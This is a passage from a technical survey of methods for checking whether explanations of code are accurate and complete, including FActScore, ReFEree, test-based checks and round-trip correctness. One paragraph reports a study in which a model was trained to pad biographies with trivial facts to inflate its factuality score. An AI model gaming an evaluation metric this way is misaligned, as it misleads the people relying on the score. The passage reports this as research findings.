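Suppose the reference for `clean_prices` is the accurate explanation from the first section: "Keeps only prices above zero, sorts them in ascending order and returns at most the first ten." Changing "ascending" to "descending" makes it false, but 16 of the 17 words still match, so single-word precision and recall are both 0.94. A true paraphrase would be "Discards anything that isn't positive, then gives back up to ten of the lowest values, smallest to largest." Only two of its 18 words, "ten" and "the", appear in the reference,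 so its precision is 0.11. BLEU also counts runs of up to four words, and the false version keeps 10 of the reference's 14 four-word runs, while the paraphrase keeps none.

BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) penalizes paraphrases less than exact matching does, because it compares embeddings of the individual words, each as used in its sentence. But learned scores of this kind can react weakly to a small change that reverses the meaning. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reports how sensitive BLEURT-20, a related score, is to faults in translated sentences. Its sensitivity was 0.81 for an entirely unrelated translation, 0.15 for a negation, 0.09 for an antonym (such as "below zero" for "above zero") and 0.05 for a changed number (such as "the first two" for "the first ten").

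Studies with people also give reasons to be cautious about such scores. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) cites a finding by Roy and colleagues that differences of less than two points do not reliably reflect human ratings of code summaries. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) cites an experiment in which BLEU and ROUGE did not correlate with how well participants understood the code. The paper proposes SIDE, a metric that needs no reference summary and uses a model trained to tell suitable summaries from unsuitable ones.

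### Checking facts separately

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a different approach for biographies. A language model splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each against a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share that the source supports:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the text

FActScore checks individual facts because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For an explanation of code, the code itself is the trusted source against which each claim is checked. The explanation of `clean_prices` that wrongly says "descending" makes three claims, two of them true, so it would score 2/3, or 0.67.

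### How ReFEree works

*ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to functions in real projects, which often depend on code defined elsewhere. In one example, a summary included the false claim that a helper, `return_package`, returns a package's name as text. The helper actually returns a module object, but readers can't tell this from the summarised function, which only calls the helper.

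To decide what to check, they had three models summarise 100 Python and Java functions and found 384 errors in the 300 summaries. Nearly all fell into four types, which became ReFEree's criteria:

| Criterion | Share of errors | What fails it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 14% | A wrong name for a function, class or variable | "Uses `urlparse`", when the code calls `urlsplit` |
| Type | 15% | A wrong kind of value | "Returns a list of URL components", when the function returns a URL as text |
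| Functionality | 35% | A wrong account of behaviour or purpose | "Recursively flattens" nested dictionaries, when the function only joins dictionaries |
| Irrelevant context | 33% | Unnecessary content, or content that the code cannot confirm | "Particularly useful in web crawlers" |

ReFEree then scores a summary in five steps:

1. It parses every file in the project and builds a graph. The nodes are items such as functions, classes and variables, and the links are relations such as calls, assignments and inheritance.
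2. It follows the links from each name in the function to the directly related definitions. For outside libraries, it uses their documentation.
3. It splits the summary into sentences.
4. It gives a language model the function, the related definitions, one sentence and one criterion. The model answers 1 if it finds no error of that type and 0 if it finds one.
5. It averages all the answers.

For a summary with *n* sentences *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S*<sub>n</sub> and criteria *C*<sub>1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>4</sub>, the formula is

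score = (1 / 4*n*) × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *f*(*S*<sub>i</sub>, *C*<sub>j</sub>)

where *f* is the model's answer. The result lies between 0 and 1. Following the links a second step, to the definitions behind the definitions, slightly reduced agreement with human ratings. Bae and colleagues attribute this to details that summaries rarely mention.

### Agreement with human ratings

Bae and colleagues tested the method on 2,055 summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5 for factual consistency. The table gives the average of three correlation coefficients (Pearson, Spearman and Kendall), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. G-Eval is a model judge that receives written criteria and steps but gives the whole summary a single score.

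| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.005 | 0.150 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.037 | 0.172 |
| FActScore, adapted to code | 0.391 | 0.355 |
| Plain model judge | 0.396 | 0.355 |
| G-Eval | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval with related definitions | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree without related definitions | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree with related definitions | 0.459 | 0.480 |

SIDE also did badly here, at -0.054 for Python and 0.025 for Java. Bae and colleagues point out that it was trained on short summaries, while these were long.

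The related definitions contribute at least as much to ReFEree's advantage over G-Eval as checking the summary sentence by sentence. On Python, ReFEree was barely better than G-Eval without the definitions, and only the combination of definitions and sentence-by-sentence checks gave a clear gain. On Java, giving G-Eval the definitions closed about three-quarters of the gap. ReFEree is also slower and more expensive, at about ten seconds and 0.42 US cents per summary, compared with one second and 0.02 cents for G-Eval.

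Even the best results are modest. ReFEree's score has a Pearson correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of their variation. Its individual checks matched the human labels about 93 per cent of the time, so averaging them into a score probably loses some of the agreement. Human raters judged whether errors would harm a reader's understanding, whereas the formula only counts failed checks. Weighting the four criteria differently barely helped, raising the Python correlation from 0.459 to 0.462, perhaps because errors of the same type can differ so much in seriousness.

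### The same error at three different scores

A summary of `clean_prices` might read: "The function takes a list of prices. It keeps only those above zero. It sorts them in ascending order. It returns the total of the first ten as a single number." The last sentence is false because the function returns a list and doesn't add anything up, so it fails the checks for type and functionality. Each of the four sentences gets four checks, so the summary passes 14 of 16 and scores 0.875.

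Four true and relevant sentences could be added: "It removes prices of exactly zero. It treats equal prices as separate entries. It accepts an empty list. It leaves the caller's list unchanged." There would then be 32 checks and still two failures, so the score would rise to 0.9375. Punctuation also affects the score. If semicolons joined the original four sentences into one, there would be only four checks, and the score would be 0.5.

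| Version | Checks | Failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text as one sentence | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Original text as four sentences | 16 | 2 | 0.875 |
| With four true sentences added | 32 | 2 | 0.9375 |

In general, *k* failed checks in *n* sentences give a score of 1 - *k*/(4*n*). If *k* stays fixed, the score approaches 1 as the text gets longer. In all three cases, the shopkeeper expects a total but gets a list.

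Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the same error lowers the score less in a longer summary, but argue that people rate summaries in the same way. When they divided the Python summaries into four groups by length, the correlation stayed between about 0.45 and 0.52 in every group. The score therefore seems to work for long summaries, but this comparison doesn't test padding, because grouping summaries of similar length largely removes its effect.

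A cut-off would not solve the problem. ReFEree gave an average score of 0.938 to 183 *docstrings* (descriptions placed inside the code) written by human developers, which people had rated 4.938 out of 5. The padded summary of `clean_prices` scores almost the same, so a cut-off high enough to reject it would also reject some accurate docstrings.

Padding can also inflate other scores, as experiments on ordinary prose show. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to fill biographies with obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person. These biographies had a FActScore of 83.0 per cent, compared with 54.0 per cent for the model's normal ones. They also falsified about half of the supported facts in some biographies, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies outscored the clean ones.

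The proposed remedy is to count only claims that are informative and do not overlap. This lowered the score of the biographies full of obvious facts to 36.2 per cent, while the normal ones still scored 49.6 per cent. It would help less with `clean_prices`, where most of the added sentences contain new information.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added random sentences from the source document to summaries that contained errors. Four of the six scores they tested rose too much, often by as much as when a person corrected the error. One exception, QuestEval, barely responded to real corrections either. The other exception was a model judge that read the whole summary. Splitting a text up can therefore make its score easier to inflate, although model judges have their own biases.

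### Serious errors, omissions and order

Averaging also gives every failed check the same weight. If every sentence in a summary misdescribed the function's behaviour but passed the other three checks, ReFEree would still give the summary 0.75. A single mistake can make a sentence fail several checks. One sentence in the benchmark attributed an invented method, `isNullOrEmpty`, to a Java library class, and human annotators marked it as failing all four criteria. The number of failed checks therefore depends partly on how the categories overlap, which has little to do with how much a mistake harms the reader.

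Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured the effect of one serious error. They had a model write paragraph-length answers to questions and then falsify or remove the most important piece of information in each. These are the results for questions with a single correct answer:

| Measure | Original answers | Key fact falsified | Key fact removed |
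|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 89.5% | 42.2% |

Falsifying the answer to the question lowered FActScore by only six points. A rule that rejects an answer if any vital claim is wrong is much more sensitive, but it also rejected 45 per cent of the original answers, some of which may have contained real errors. The rule also depends on which claims a model labels as vital. For `clean_prices`, a claim about what the function returns is surely vital, but the claim that it accepts an empty list probably isn't.

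Scores based only on the claims present measure descriptive accuracy and ignore coverage, as Min and colleagues and Bae and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the key fact did not lower FActScore, and ReFEree would give "Returns a list of prices" full marks if it made no errors. Measuring coverage requires a list of what the explanation should include. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compiles such a list for general text by having a model rate facts for relevance and centrality.

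Checking claims separately can also miss errors in how they fit together. For example, a description might read, "It takes the first ten prices above zero. It sorts them in ascending order." Both claims might pass, because the code does take the first ten and does sort. But the code sorts first, so from a list of twelve valid prices it returns the ten lowest, while the order described would return the ten that came earliest in the list.

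Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this weakness with summaries of books and television episodes. They rearranged true events into a misleading order and measured how often a score ranked the correct version higher. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, did so 50.45 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The same model reached 64.23 per cent when it judged the whole text at once. Their method checks both the individual facts and the order of events, and it beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points.

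### A benchmark of deliberately faulty summaries

Bae and colleagues tested ReFEree on summaries that ChatGPT was told to write with at least one false sentence each. They did this because they found that ordinary summaries had too few errors, unevenly spread across the four types, to test the method properly. Three model labellers proposed ratings, and three people reviewed and corrected them.

Only 57 of the 1,825 Python summaries received the top rating, so the correlations mostly show how well a method ranks faulty summaries by how faulty they are. A developer with an ordinary summary more often needs to know whether it contains any errors.

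The design also favours ReFEree. The prompt for writing false sentences described the same four error types that ReFEree checks for, and none of the rival methods received that list. The prompt also steered ChatGPT towards mistakes that come from ignoring related definitions, which probably increased the benefit of supplying those definitions. However, the four types come from errors that models had made without being asked to.

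False alarms would matter more with natural summaries. On the benchmark, about 5 per cent of functionality checks were false alarms. Suppose a stronger model misdescribes the code's behaviour in 30 of 1,000 sentences and the false-alarm rate stays the same. The check would wrongly flag about 49 of the 970 accurate sentences. Even if it caught all 30 errors, only 38 per cent of its flags would be correct. Complex code makes this worse, since the check's error rate rose from 2.6 per cent for functions with no dependencies to 10.6 per cent for those with eleven or more.

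Bae and colleagues report a correlation for only one set of natural summaries, the developers' docstrings. ReFEree's correlation was 0.304, well below its results on the benchmark but far above G-Eval's 0.006. Both figures are hard to interpret because nearly all the docstrings had top ratings, which left little variation to predict.

### Atomic facts or named entities

Splitting an explanation into sentences, as ReFEree does, is easy, but a sentence with one false claim out of three fails the check just as an entirely false one does. Checking atomic facts separately avoids this problem. On the benchmark, however, FActScore, which uses atomic facts, agreed with human ratings no better than ReFEree did without related definitions. This is the fairer comparison because FActScore didn't receive the definitions either. Splitting can also introduce errors, since the model that extracts the claims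 may rewrite them. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy claims word for word so that it doesn't correct a mistake before the check.

A third option is to trace *entities*, such as variables, functions and classes, from a summary back to the code, as Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) do in *ETF*. A parser lists the entities in the code, and a language model finds those in the summary. If an entity in the summary has no match in the code, the sentences that mention it count as ungrounded. For each match, a model judges whether the sentences about that entity describe it correctly.

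The second check is needed because a summary can use real names and still be wrong. The Java method `getJobID` takes a job's name and always returns -1. A model described it as connecting to a database to look up the job, apparently guessing from the method's name.

Maharaj and colleagues tested the method on 411 summaries that seven models wrote for Java code, with no planted errors. Human experts found that only 3 per cent of the entity descriptions were wrong, but these errors affected 31.6 per cent of the summaries. An average over entities would make the collection look almost perfect. Maharaj and colleagues instead count a summary as faulty if it describes even one entity wrongly, so adding correct descriptions cannot hide an error. But a single false alarm then marks an accurate summary as faulty, and false alarms are more likely in longer summaries.

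With GPT-4o as the checker, entity tracing reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 in identifying faulty summaries. The same model scored 0.28 when it looked for wrongly described entities in the whole summary. This second method is a weak baseline, since approving every summary would have scored 0.41.

Entity tracing works well for invented names. If a summary of `clean_prices` mentioned a `min_price` setting, a search of the code would show that there is none. But tracing can't catch a false claim that names nothing in the code, such as "arranges the output from highest to lowest", although a check of atomic facts could. Maharaj and colleagues warn that the method can also miss a reworded entity, along with any false claim about it. For example, one summary referred to Java's `PreparedStatement` as a "prepared statement".

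## Can running the code show that an explanation is false?

A single run can show that an explanation is false if the code's output differs from the output the explanation implies. One explanation of `clean_prices` begins "Removes negative prices". Zero is not negative, so the input [0, 5] should come back unchanged, but the code returns [5]. The input [-1, 5] would not expose the error, because the code returns [5], as the explanation implies.

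Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) automated this kind of check in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* and called it *document testing*. A language model writes tests from a comment, and the tests run against the code. The method assumes only that accurate comments lead to a higher share of passing tests than inaccurate ones, so the model doesn't have to write perfect tests.

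### Errors in 540 generated comments

To test the idea, Kang and colleagues needed comments of known accuracy. They had three models write a comment for each of 180 public methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. They then compared the 540 comments with the code and with the developers' own comments, and counted a comment as inaccurate if even one statement in it was false. At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, as were a third of those by GPT-3.5 (which the paper calls GPT-3) and about a fifth of GPT-4's. All three models are now long out of date, so these rates are only of historical interest.

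Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's errors into four types:

| Error type | Example | Can a test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated intent | The comment allows every compression method in a list, but the developers support only four. | Rarely |
| Hallucinated reference | The comment mentions a method, `addOption`, that the relevant classes don't have. | Rarely |
| Lacking code context | According to the comment, a returned object holds locations in the source code, but its class has no such fields. | Often |
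| Code mischaracterisation | The comment promises an exception, but the code returns NaN. | Often |

The last two types were more common. In the NaN example, a method takes the shape parameter of a Gamma distribution, which must be positive. If it isn't, the method returns NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results. GPT-3.5 wrote that the method throws a `MathException`. A developer who believed this might write code to catch the exception. That code would never run, and the NaN would pass unnoticed into later calculations. A test that supplies -1 and checks for the exception would fail and expose the mistake.

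Nine existing techniques did not find such errors reliably. Kang and colleagues tested them on the 141 GPT-3.5 comments they could label unambiguously. The techniques included detectors of mismatched comments, direct questions to GPT-3.5, and similarity scores such as BLEU. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy, and the lowest p-value was 0.156. A sample of 141 may be too small to detect a weak relationship, but a relationship that weak would be of little use for filtering comments.

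### From a comment to a score

Document testing has five steps:

1. A program collects the comment, the method's name and parameters, basic information about its class, and existing tests to serve as examples. It leaves out the body of the method, because a model that saw the code might write tests to fit the code instead of the comment.
2. GPT-3.5 lists the testable properties in the comment, in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
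3. For each property, GPT-3.5 writes three tests.
4. The program adds each test to the project's most similar test file and runs it. Tests that don't compile are ignored.
5. The comment's score is *n*<sub>p</sub> - *w* *n*<sub>f</sub>, where *n*<sub>p</sub> is the number of passing tests, *n*<sub>f</sub> the number of failing tests and *w* the weight of a failure.

The score comes from Bayes' rule. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and *p*<sub>2</sub> the chance if it is inaccurate. Each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>, and each failure multiplies them by (1 - *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 - *p*<sub>2</sub>). If *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.6, a pass raises the odds by a third and a failure halves them, so one failure cancels about 2.4 passes. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications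 into the weighted sum in step 5.

The derivation treats the tests as independent evidence, although three tests of one misread property will probably fail together. In practice the best weights were above 10, and Kang and colleagues used 100 for their main results. At that weight, a single failure outweighs any realistic number of passes. The high weight suits their definition of accuracy, under which one false statement makes a comment inaccurate. It also prevents the padding problem that affects ReFEree's average, since extra true sentences can't offset a failed test. But a long, accurate comment produces more tests, so it is more likely to get a faulty one.

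The pipeline has only limited protection against badly written tests. It ignores tests that don't compile, and it lists the properties first, which reduces the number of tests unrelated to the comment. But no step checks whether a test that compiles follows from the comment.

### How well the score separates comments

Tests written from accurate comments passed significantly more often than tests written from inaccurate ones (p = 0.002). The difference was clearer for comments that misdescribed behaviour, and Kang and colleagues left the other inaccurate comments out of the rest of their analysis. A randomly chosen accurate comment had a probability of about 0.67 of scoring higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one (the ROC-AUC), compared with 0.5 for guessing. For StarCoder's comments, the ROC-AUC was 0.63.

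One possible cut-off rejected 46 per cent of the inaccurate comments and kept 72 per cent of the accurate ones. If 30 of 90 comments were inaccurate, this cut-off would leave about 16 inaccurate and 43 accurate comments, so the inaccurate share would fall only from 33 to 27 per cent.

A failed test can be more useful than the score because it points to a particular claim. GPT-3.5 wrote that one method returns `null` for an unknown column. The resulting test failed because the method throws an exception instead, so a developer could see at once which phrase was wrong.

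Other failures were misleading because the comments were accurate. Several tests of one comment failed because they tried to read a file that didn't exist. Another comment described a method as deprecated, meaning developers should stop using it. GPT-3.5 generated a test that checked whether calling the method had no effect, although the comment didn't say this, and the test failed because the method still worked.

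### Using new code to check the tests

Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, added a stronger filter. They could not compare their tool directly with document testing because Kang and colleagues had not published an implementation. CASCADE also has a model write tests from the documentation. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the same documentation, and the tests run on that too:

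| Original code | New code | What CASCADE does |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Treats the test as evidence of a mismatch |
| Fails | Fails | Ignores the test, which is probably wrong |
| Passes | Passes | Ignores the test |
| Passes | Fails | Reports nothing for this function, because the new code is probably wrong |

For example, the documentation of the Java method `startsWithAny` described it as case-insensitive. A test checked that "HELLO world!" starts with "hell". The original code is case-sensitive, so the test failed on it, but the test would pass on code written from the documentation. A badly written test might require the text to start with every string in a list rather than any one of them. That test would fail on both versions, so CASCADE would ignore it.

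Kiecker and colleagues tested CASCADE on 71 mismatches that Java developers had later corrected, along with the 71 corrected versions. Using failing tests alone, it produced 41 correct reports and 27 false alarms. The full filter reduced these to 15 and 2, raising precision from 0.60 to 0.88 but lowering recall from 0.59 to 0.21.

Precision dropped to 0.39 when mismatches were rarer, with nine consistent functions for every inconsistent one. The results on real projects were similar, although most of that work used an older model. In the nine projects that Kiecker and colleagues list, 30 of CASCADE's 74 reports were genuine, and 17 of those were minor. The researchers reported the other 13 to the projects, and 10 have been fixed. Some of these turned out to be faults in the code, not the documentation.

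The filter can fail because the same model writes both the tests and the new code. Both false alarms in the main experiment arose when the model wrote the same wrong assumption into the tests and the new code about something the documentation left unclear.

### Starting from the code's behaviour

*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) avoided wrong expected values by starting from the code's actual results. EvoSuite, a program that generates tests automatically, runs the code and records what it returns. A model then judges whether each recorded result fits the documentation. For `clean_prices`, the recorded result for [0, 5] might be [5], and the model would have to decide whether this fits "removes negative prices".

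Every recorded result is true of the code, so the remaining risk is that the model misjudges it. Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge each test five times as written and five times with its condition reversed, then combined the answers. When they left out the reversed version, a low score identified mismatches no better than chance.

The evaluation of METAMON used 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, half of them with results from deliberately altered code. METAMON's precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.48. Most pairs scored exactly zero, either because the model could not decide or because its answers cancelled out. Vague documentation and weak reasoning were among the reasons. In one case, GPT-3.5 accepted a wrong result because it concluded that one half is less than one third.

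### Turning prose into executable conditions

Each test so far checks one chosen input. A *postcondition* is a statement that must hold after every successful run of a function, whatever the input. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had models write postconditions from prose as lines of ordinary code. Two possible postconditions for the "negative prices" explanation are:

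```python
assert all(p >= 0 for p in result)
assert result == sorted(p for p in prices if p >= 0)[:10]
```

Both tests follow from the explanation, but only the second can show that the explanation is false. The first checks that no negative prices remain, and the code passes it. The second also checks that the function keeps zeros, and the code fails it on [0, 5] because it removes the zero.

Endres and colleagues measured both correctness and strength. A postcondition was correct if a known good program satisfied it on every test input. Its strength was the share of faulty programs that it rejected. They tested the method on 164 short Python problems. These are GPT-4's results when it saw only the prose:

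| Prompt | Correct on a single attempt | Faulty programs rejected by correct postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63% | 85% |
| Asking for one aspect of the behaviour | 77% | 52% |

With ten attempts and the second prompt, GPT-4 wrote at least one correct postcondition for 96 per cent of the problems. Simpler conditions were easier to get right but caught fewer faults. Endres and colleagues classified 900 postconditions by hand, and nearly half checked the type of the result, such as whether it is a whole number. Type checks were the weakest kind and rejected only 27 per cent of the faulty programs on average.

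The postconditions did less well on real projects, catching 64 of 525 historical Java bugs across two models and two prompts. They could not express which exceptions a method should throw, so they would miss the error in the NaN example.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, tested five models on 420 Python and Java methods from real projects. The models saw the code, the prose or both. Averaged over these settings, 62.9 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's single attempts were correct, but only 20.7 per cent were also complete, meaning they rejected every faulty version of the method. GPT-5 was correct less often (48.3 per cent) but complete more often (25.5 per cent).

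Zhang and Zhai also examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions. In 54 per cent, the model had misused the specification language, which a better prompt can partly fix. In another 34 per cent, it had required behaviour that neither the code nor the documentation supported. If the postconditions were used to check an explanation, these invented requirements would produce false alarms, while weak postconditions would miss false explanations.

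Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, illustrate the first problem with a function that finds the largest number in a list. A model might wrongly assume the answer can't be negative, and its postcondition would then reject -2, the correct answer for [-5, -2, -10]. Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 models to formalise 40 descriptions completely, and no model succeeded on all of them. Automatically generated tests also exposed wrong answers that the original, handwritten tests had accepted.

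### Trying a claim on many inputs

A postcondition still has to be checked on actual inputs. *Property-based testing* generates many inputs and checks the same property on each. In Python, the Hypothesis library tests 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a simpler one. For the "negative prices" explanation, the simplest counterexample is [0], for which the code returns an empty list.

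As with unit tests, passing on many inputs does not prove that a claim holds for all inputs. The claim about "the rest" of the prices is false only for lists with more than ten valid prices, so a generator that produces only shorter lists would never produce a counterexample.

The property can also be too weak. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that loses some of its input but still passes any test that checks only whether the output is in order.

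Coding agents can now write such tests for large programs. Naziri and colleagues ran an agent on ten of them, including databases and compilers. Of the agent's tests, 78 per cent checked a property stated in the documentation. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated recent reports by other people. Of the other 136, maintainers have confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), agents must find planted bugs in Python libraries by testing properties from the documentation. The best agent found 83 per cent of the bugs.

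These results measure how well agents find bugs, not how reliably they identify false explanations. Someone still has to decide whether each failure is a real conflict. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the same kind of agent to produce 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages. They reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56 per cent valid. The two reviewers agreed only modestly before discussing their differences (kappa = 0.31). In one failed test, a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendars, but accepted that it was confusing.

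### Claims that tests cannot settle

Some claims have no simple test. If a model explains that `clean_prices` returns ten prices "to keep the list readable", running the code can confirm the limit but not the reason for it. Claims about intended use, as in the compression example, are also hard to test because the intention may not appear in the code.

Claims about efficiency are partly testable. Suppose an explanation includes the claim that the running time of `clean_prices` grows in proportion to the length of the list. This is false in general, because sorting takes slightly longer per item as lists grow. Timing the function on lists of different lengths would give some evidence, but the increase per item is small and other activity on the computer could obscure it.

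Other behaviour is testable in principle but hard to observe. Naziri and colleagues tested cronie, a program that runs commands at scheduled times. A test can show how cronie reads a line of its schedule only if it exceeds one of the program's limits.

Tests written from an explanation also tend to miss what it leaves out. "Returns a list of prices" is true of every successful run of `clean_prices`, so tests that follow from it will pass. An omission causes a failure only if the model fills the gap incorrectly when writing the tests. This happened when CASCADE examined a Rust function that sets a value. The documentation omitted the function's return value, and the model wrote tests that checked for the new value. They failed because the function returns the difference between the new value and the old one.

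## How can one measure what an explanation leaves out?

The direct method is to list the code's behaviours and count how many the explanation mentions. "Keeps only prices above zero and sorts them in ascending order" is true of `clean_prices`, but it covers two of the three behaviours because it omits the limit of ten. The score depends on who wrote the list. If someone added five minor behaviours, the same explanation would cover two of eight.

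### Who makes the list

Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, looked for omissions by checking explanations against the parts of the program. They had Codex, an early OpenAI model for code (not the later coding agent of that name), write five step-by-step explanations for each of four short teaching programs. Four researchers read the 20 explanations together, judged whether each one explained every part of the code, and marked each line of the explanation right or wrong.

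Eighteen of the 20 explanations covered every part of the code, but only 117 of their 174 lines (67.2 per cent) were correct. Codex often reversed comparisons, for instance describing `speed > 100` as a check that the speed was less than 100. Because false claims don't count towards coverage, true coverage was below 90 per cent. The researchers marked strictly, except that they did not require an explanation to mention that a variable gets its starting value. They had to decide what was important even though the program itself served as the list of what to explain.

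A language model can also list the omissions. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to list the parts of the code that a summary does not address, then score the summary's completeness from 1 to 7. The prompt penalises a summary for omitting any information in the code, so a good one-line summary scores badly. Ordinary prompts led to the same problem in the *DocPrism* experiment.

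A third way is to change the code, as Khatib did, and see whether the summary changes too. Suppose the limit in `clean_prices` went from ten to twenty and the model wrote the same summary both times. That summary either leaves out the limit or gets it wrong for one version. The method finds such gaps without a handwritten list, but it can't show whether a reader would care about them.

### Which behaviours matter

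*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) ranks the items on its lists. The benchmark tests whether agents can update the user documentation of open-source projects after a code change or a reported gap. The lists for the 205 tasks that need an update contain 3,273 criteria, or about 16 per task, and each criterion checks one thing. For a code change that lets a settings file hold several documents, for example, separate criteria check whether the new text says that the program reads them in order, that later values take precedence and that nested settings merge.

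Each criterion has a priority from P0 to P3. A P0 failure is serious enough on its own to require a revision, such as omitting something the reader needs for the main task. The score is

score = 100 × max(0, criteria passed - prohibited items included) / criteria that apply

and it cannot exceed 60 if any P0 criterion fails. Prohibited items include invented commands and unsafe instructions.

A list for `clean_prices` might have five criteria: the filter, the order, the limit of ten, the result for an empty list, and leaving the caller's list unchanged. An explanation that states everything except the limit passes four of the five and earns 80. If the limit is a P0 criterion, as it should be for a shopkeeper who adds up the output, omitting it caps the score at 60. Liu and colleagues chose this cap as a policy and did not derive it from the harm that such omissions cause, but it stops minor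 details from making up for a serious gap, which they can do in ReFEree's average.

Models write these lists too, but in several stages. One model studies the change and the project and drafts the criteria. It then compares several candidate updates to find differences that the draft overlooked, and a model from another family challenges the result. For 21 tasks, Liu and colleagues compared the lists with criteria that project maintainers had supplied independently. Recall, weighted toward the important criteria, was 0.892. This suggests that the lists miss little of what maintainers want, but recall does not measure how many of the lists' other criteria maintainers would consider unnecessary.

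In an audit of 1,267 updates, 45.5 per cent had a gap that would keep the reader from completing the task, 36.6 per cent had technical inaccuracies, and 6.1 per cent contained fabricated content. These figures describe documentation for a product's users and may not hold for the summaries that agents attach to their own code.

### Rebuilding the code from its description

A *round trip* uses tests instead of the list. A model describes the code, a second model (or the same one in a separate session) writes new code from the description, and tests compare the new code with the original. Back-translation, a related method, compares the meanings of two descriptions instead.

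From "Keeps only prices above zero and sorts them in ascending order", a model would probably write something like this:

```python
def func(prices):
    return sorted(p for p in prices if p > 0)
```

| Input | Original code | Rebuilt code |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 0, -2, 9, 1] | [1, 4, 9] | [1, 4, 9] |
| [5, -1, 3] | [3, 5] | [3, 5] |
| The whole numbers from 12 down to 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 12 |

The third test fails because the description omitted the limit. With only the first two tests, the rebuilt function would pass and the omission would go unnoticed. The tests therefore implicitly determine which behaviours the description has to cover. A failure also doesn't show whether the description was incomplete or false. A false description, such as "Removes negative prices, sorts the others in ascending order and returns at most the first ten", would also cause a failure on any test whose input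 contains a zero.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned the idea into a score. Let *x* be the original code, *y* a description of it and *x̂* the code that a model writes from *y*. Round-trip correctness is the expected similarity between *x̂* and *x*, which one can estimate by sampling *N*<sub>f</sub> descriptions and *N*<sub>b</sub> rebuilds of each:

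RTC(*x*) ≈ (1 / (*N*<sub>f</sub> *N*<sub>b</sub>)) × Σ<sub>y</sub> Σ<sub>x̂</sub> sim(*x̂*, *x*)

In most of their experiments, sim is 1 if the new code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. They sampled three descriptions and one rebuild from each.

In one example, Gemini Pro had to describe part of a function that skips recently seen items. That part updates a set of counts, but only once a list of recent items is full. The first description explained the update but omitted the condition, the second included both, and the third was wrong. Only the code generated from the second description passed, so the score was 1/3. Allamanis and colleagues often saw descriptions omit an important part of the logic.

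### Subtracting what the model could guess

A model may rebuild code correctly without learning anything from the description. In these experiments it saw the surrounding code, with a comment containing the description in place of the missing part. To measure how much the description contributed, Allamanis and colleagues replaced it with an uninformative instruction, "TODO: Implement.", and subtracted the resulting score. The difference is the *forward lift*:

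*L*(*x*) = RTC(*x*) - (average similarity with the uninformative instruction)

A positive lift means the description helped, and a negative one suggests it confused the model. A lift near zero could mean either that the description was uninformative or that the code was easy to guess.

The table shows results from early 2024 for six of the seven models tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. All six are now obsolete. The second column gives the share of problems each model solved from the original human-written description. The last column is the round-trip score minus the lift.

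| Model | Solved from human description | Round-trip correctness | Forward lift (points) | Rebuilt without a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | -0.2 | 8.5% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 9.8 | 8.5% |
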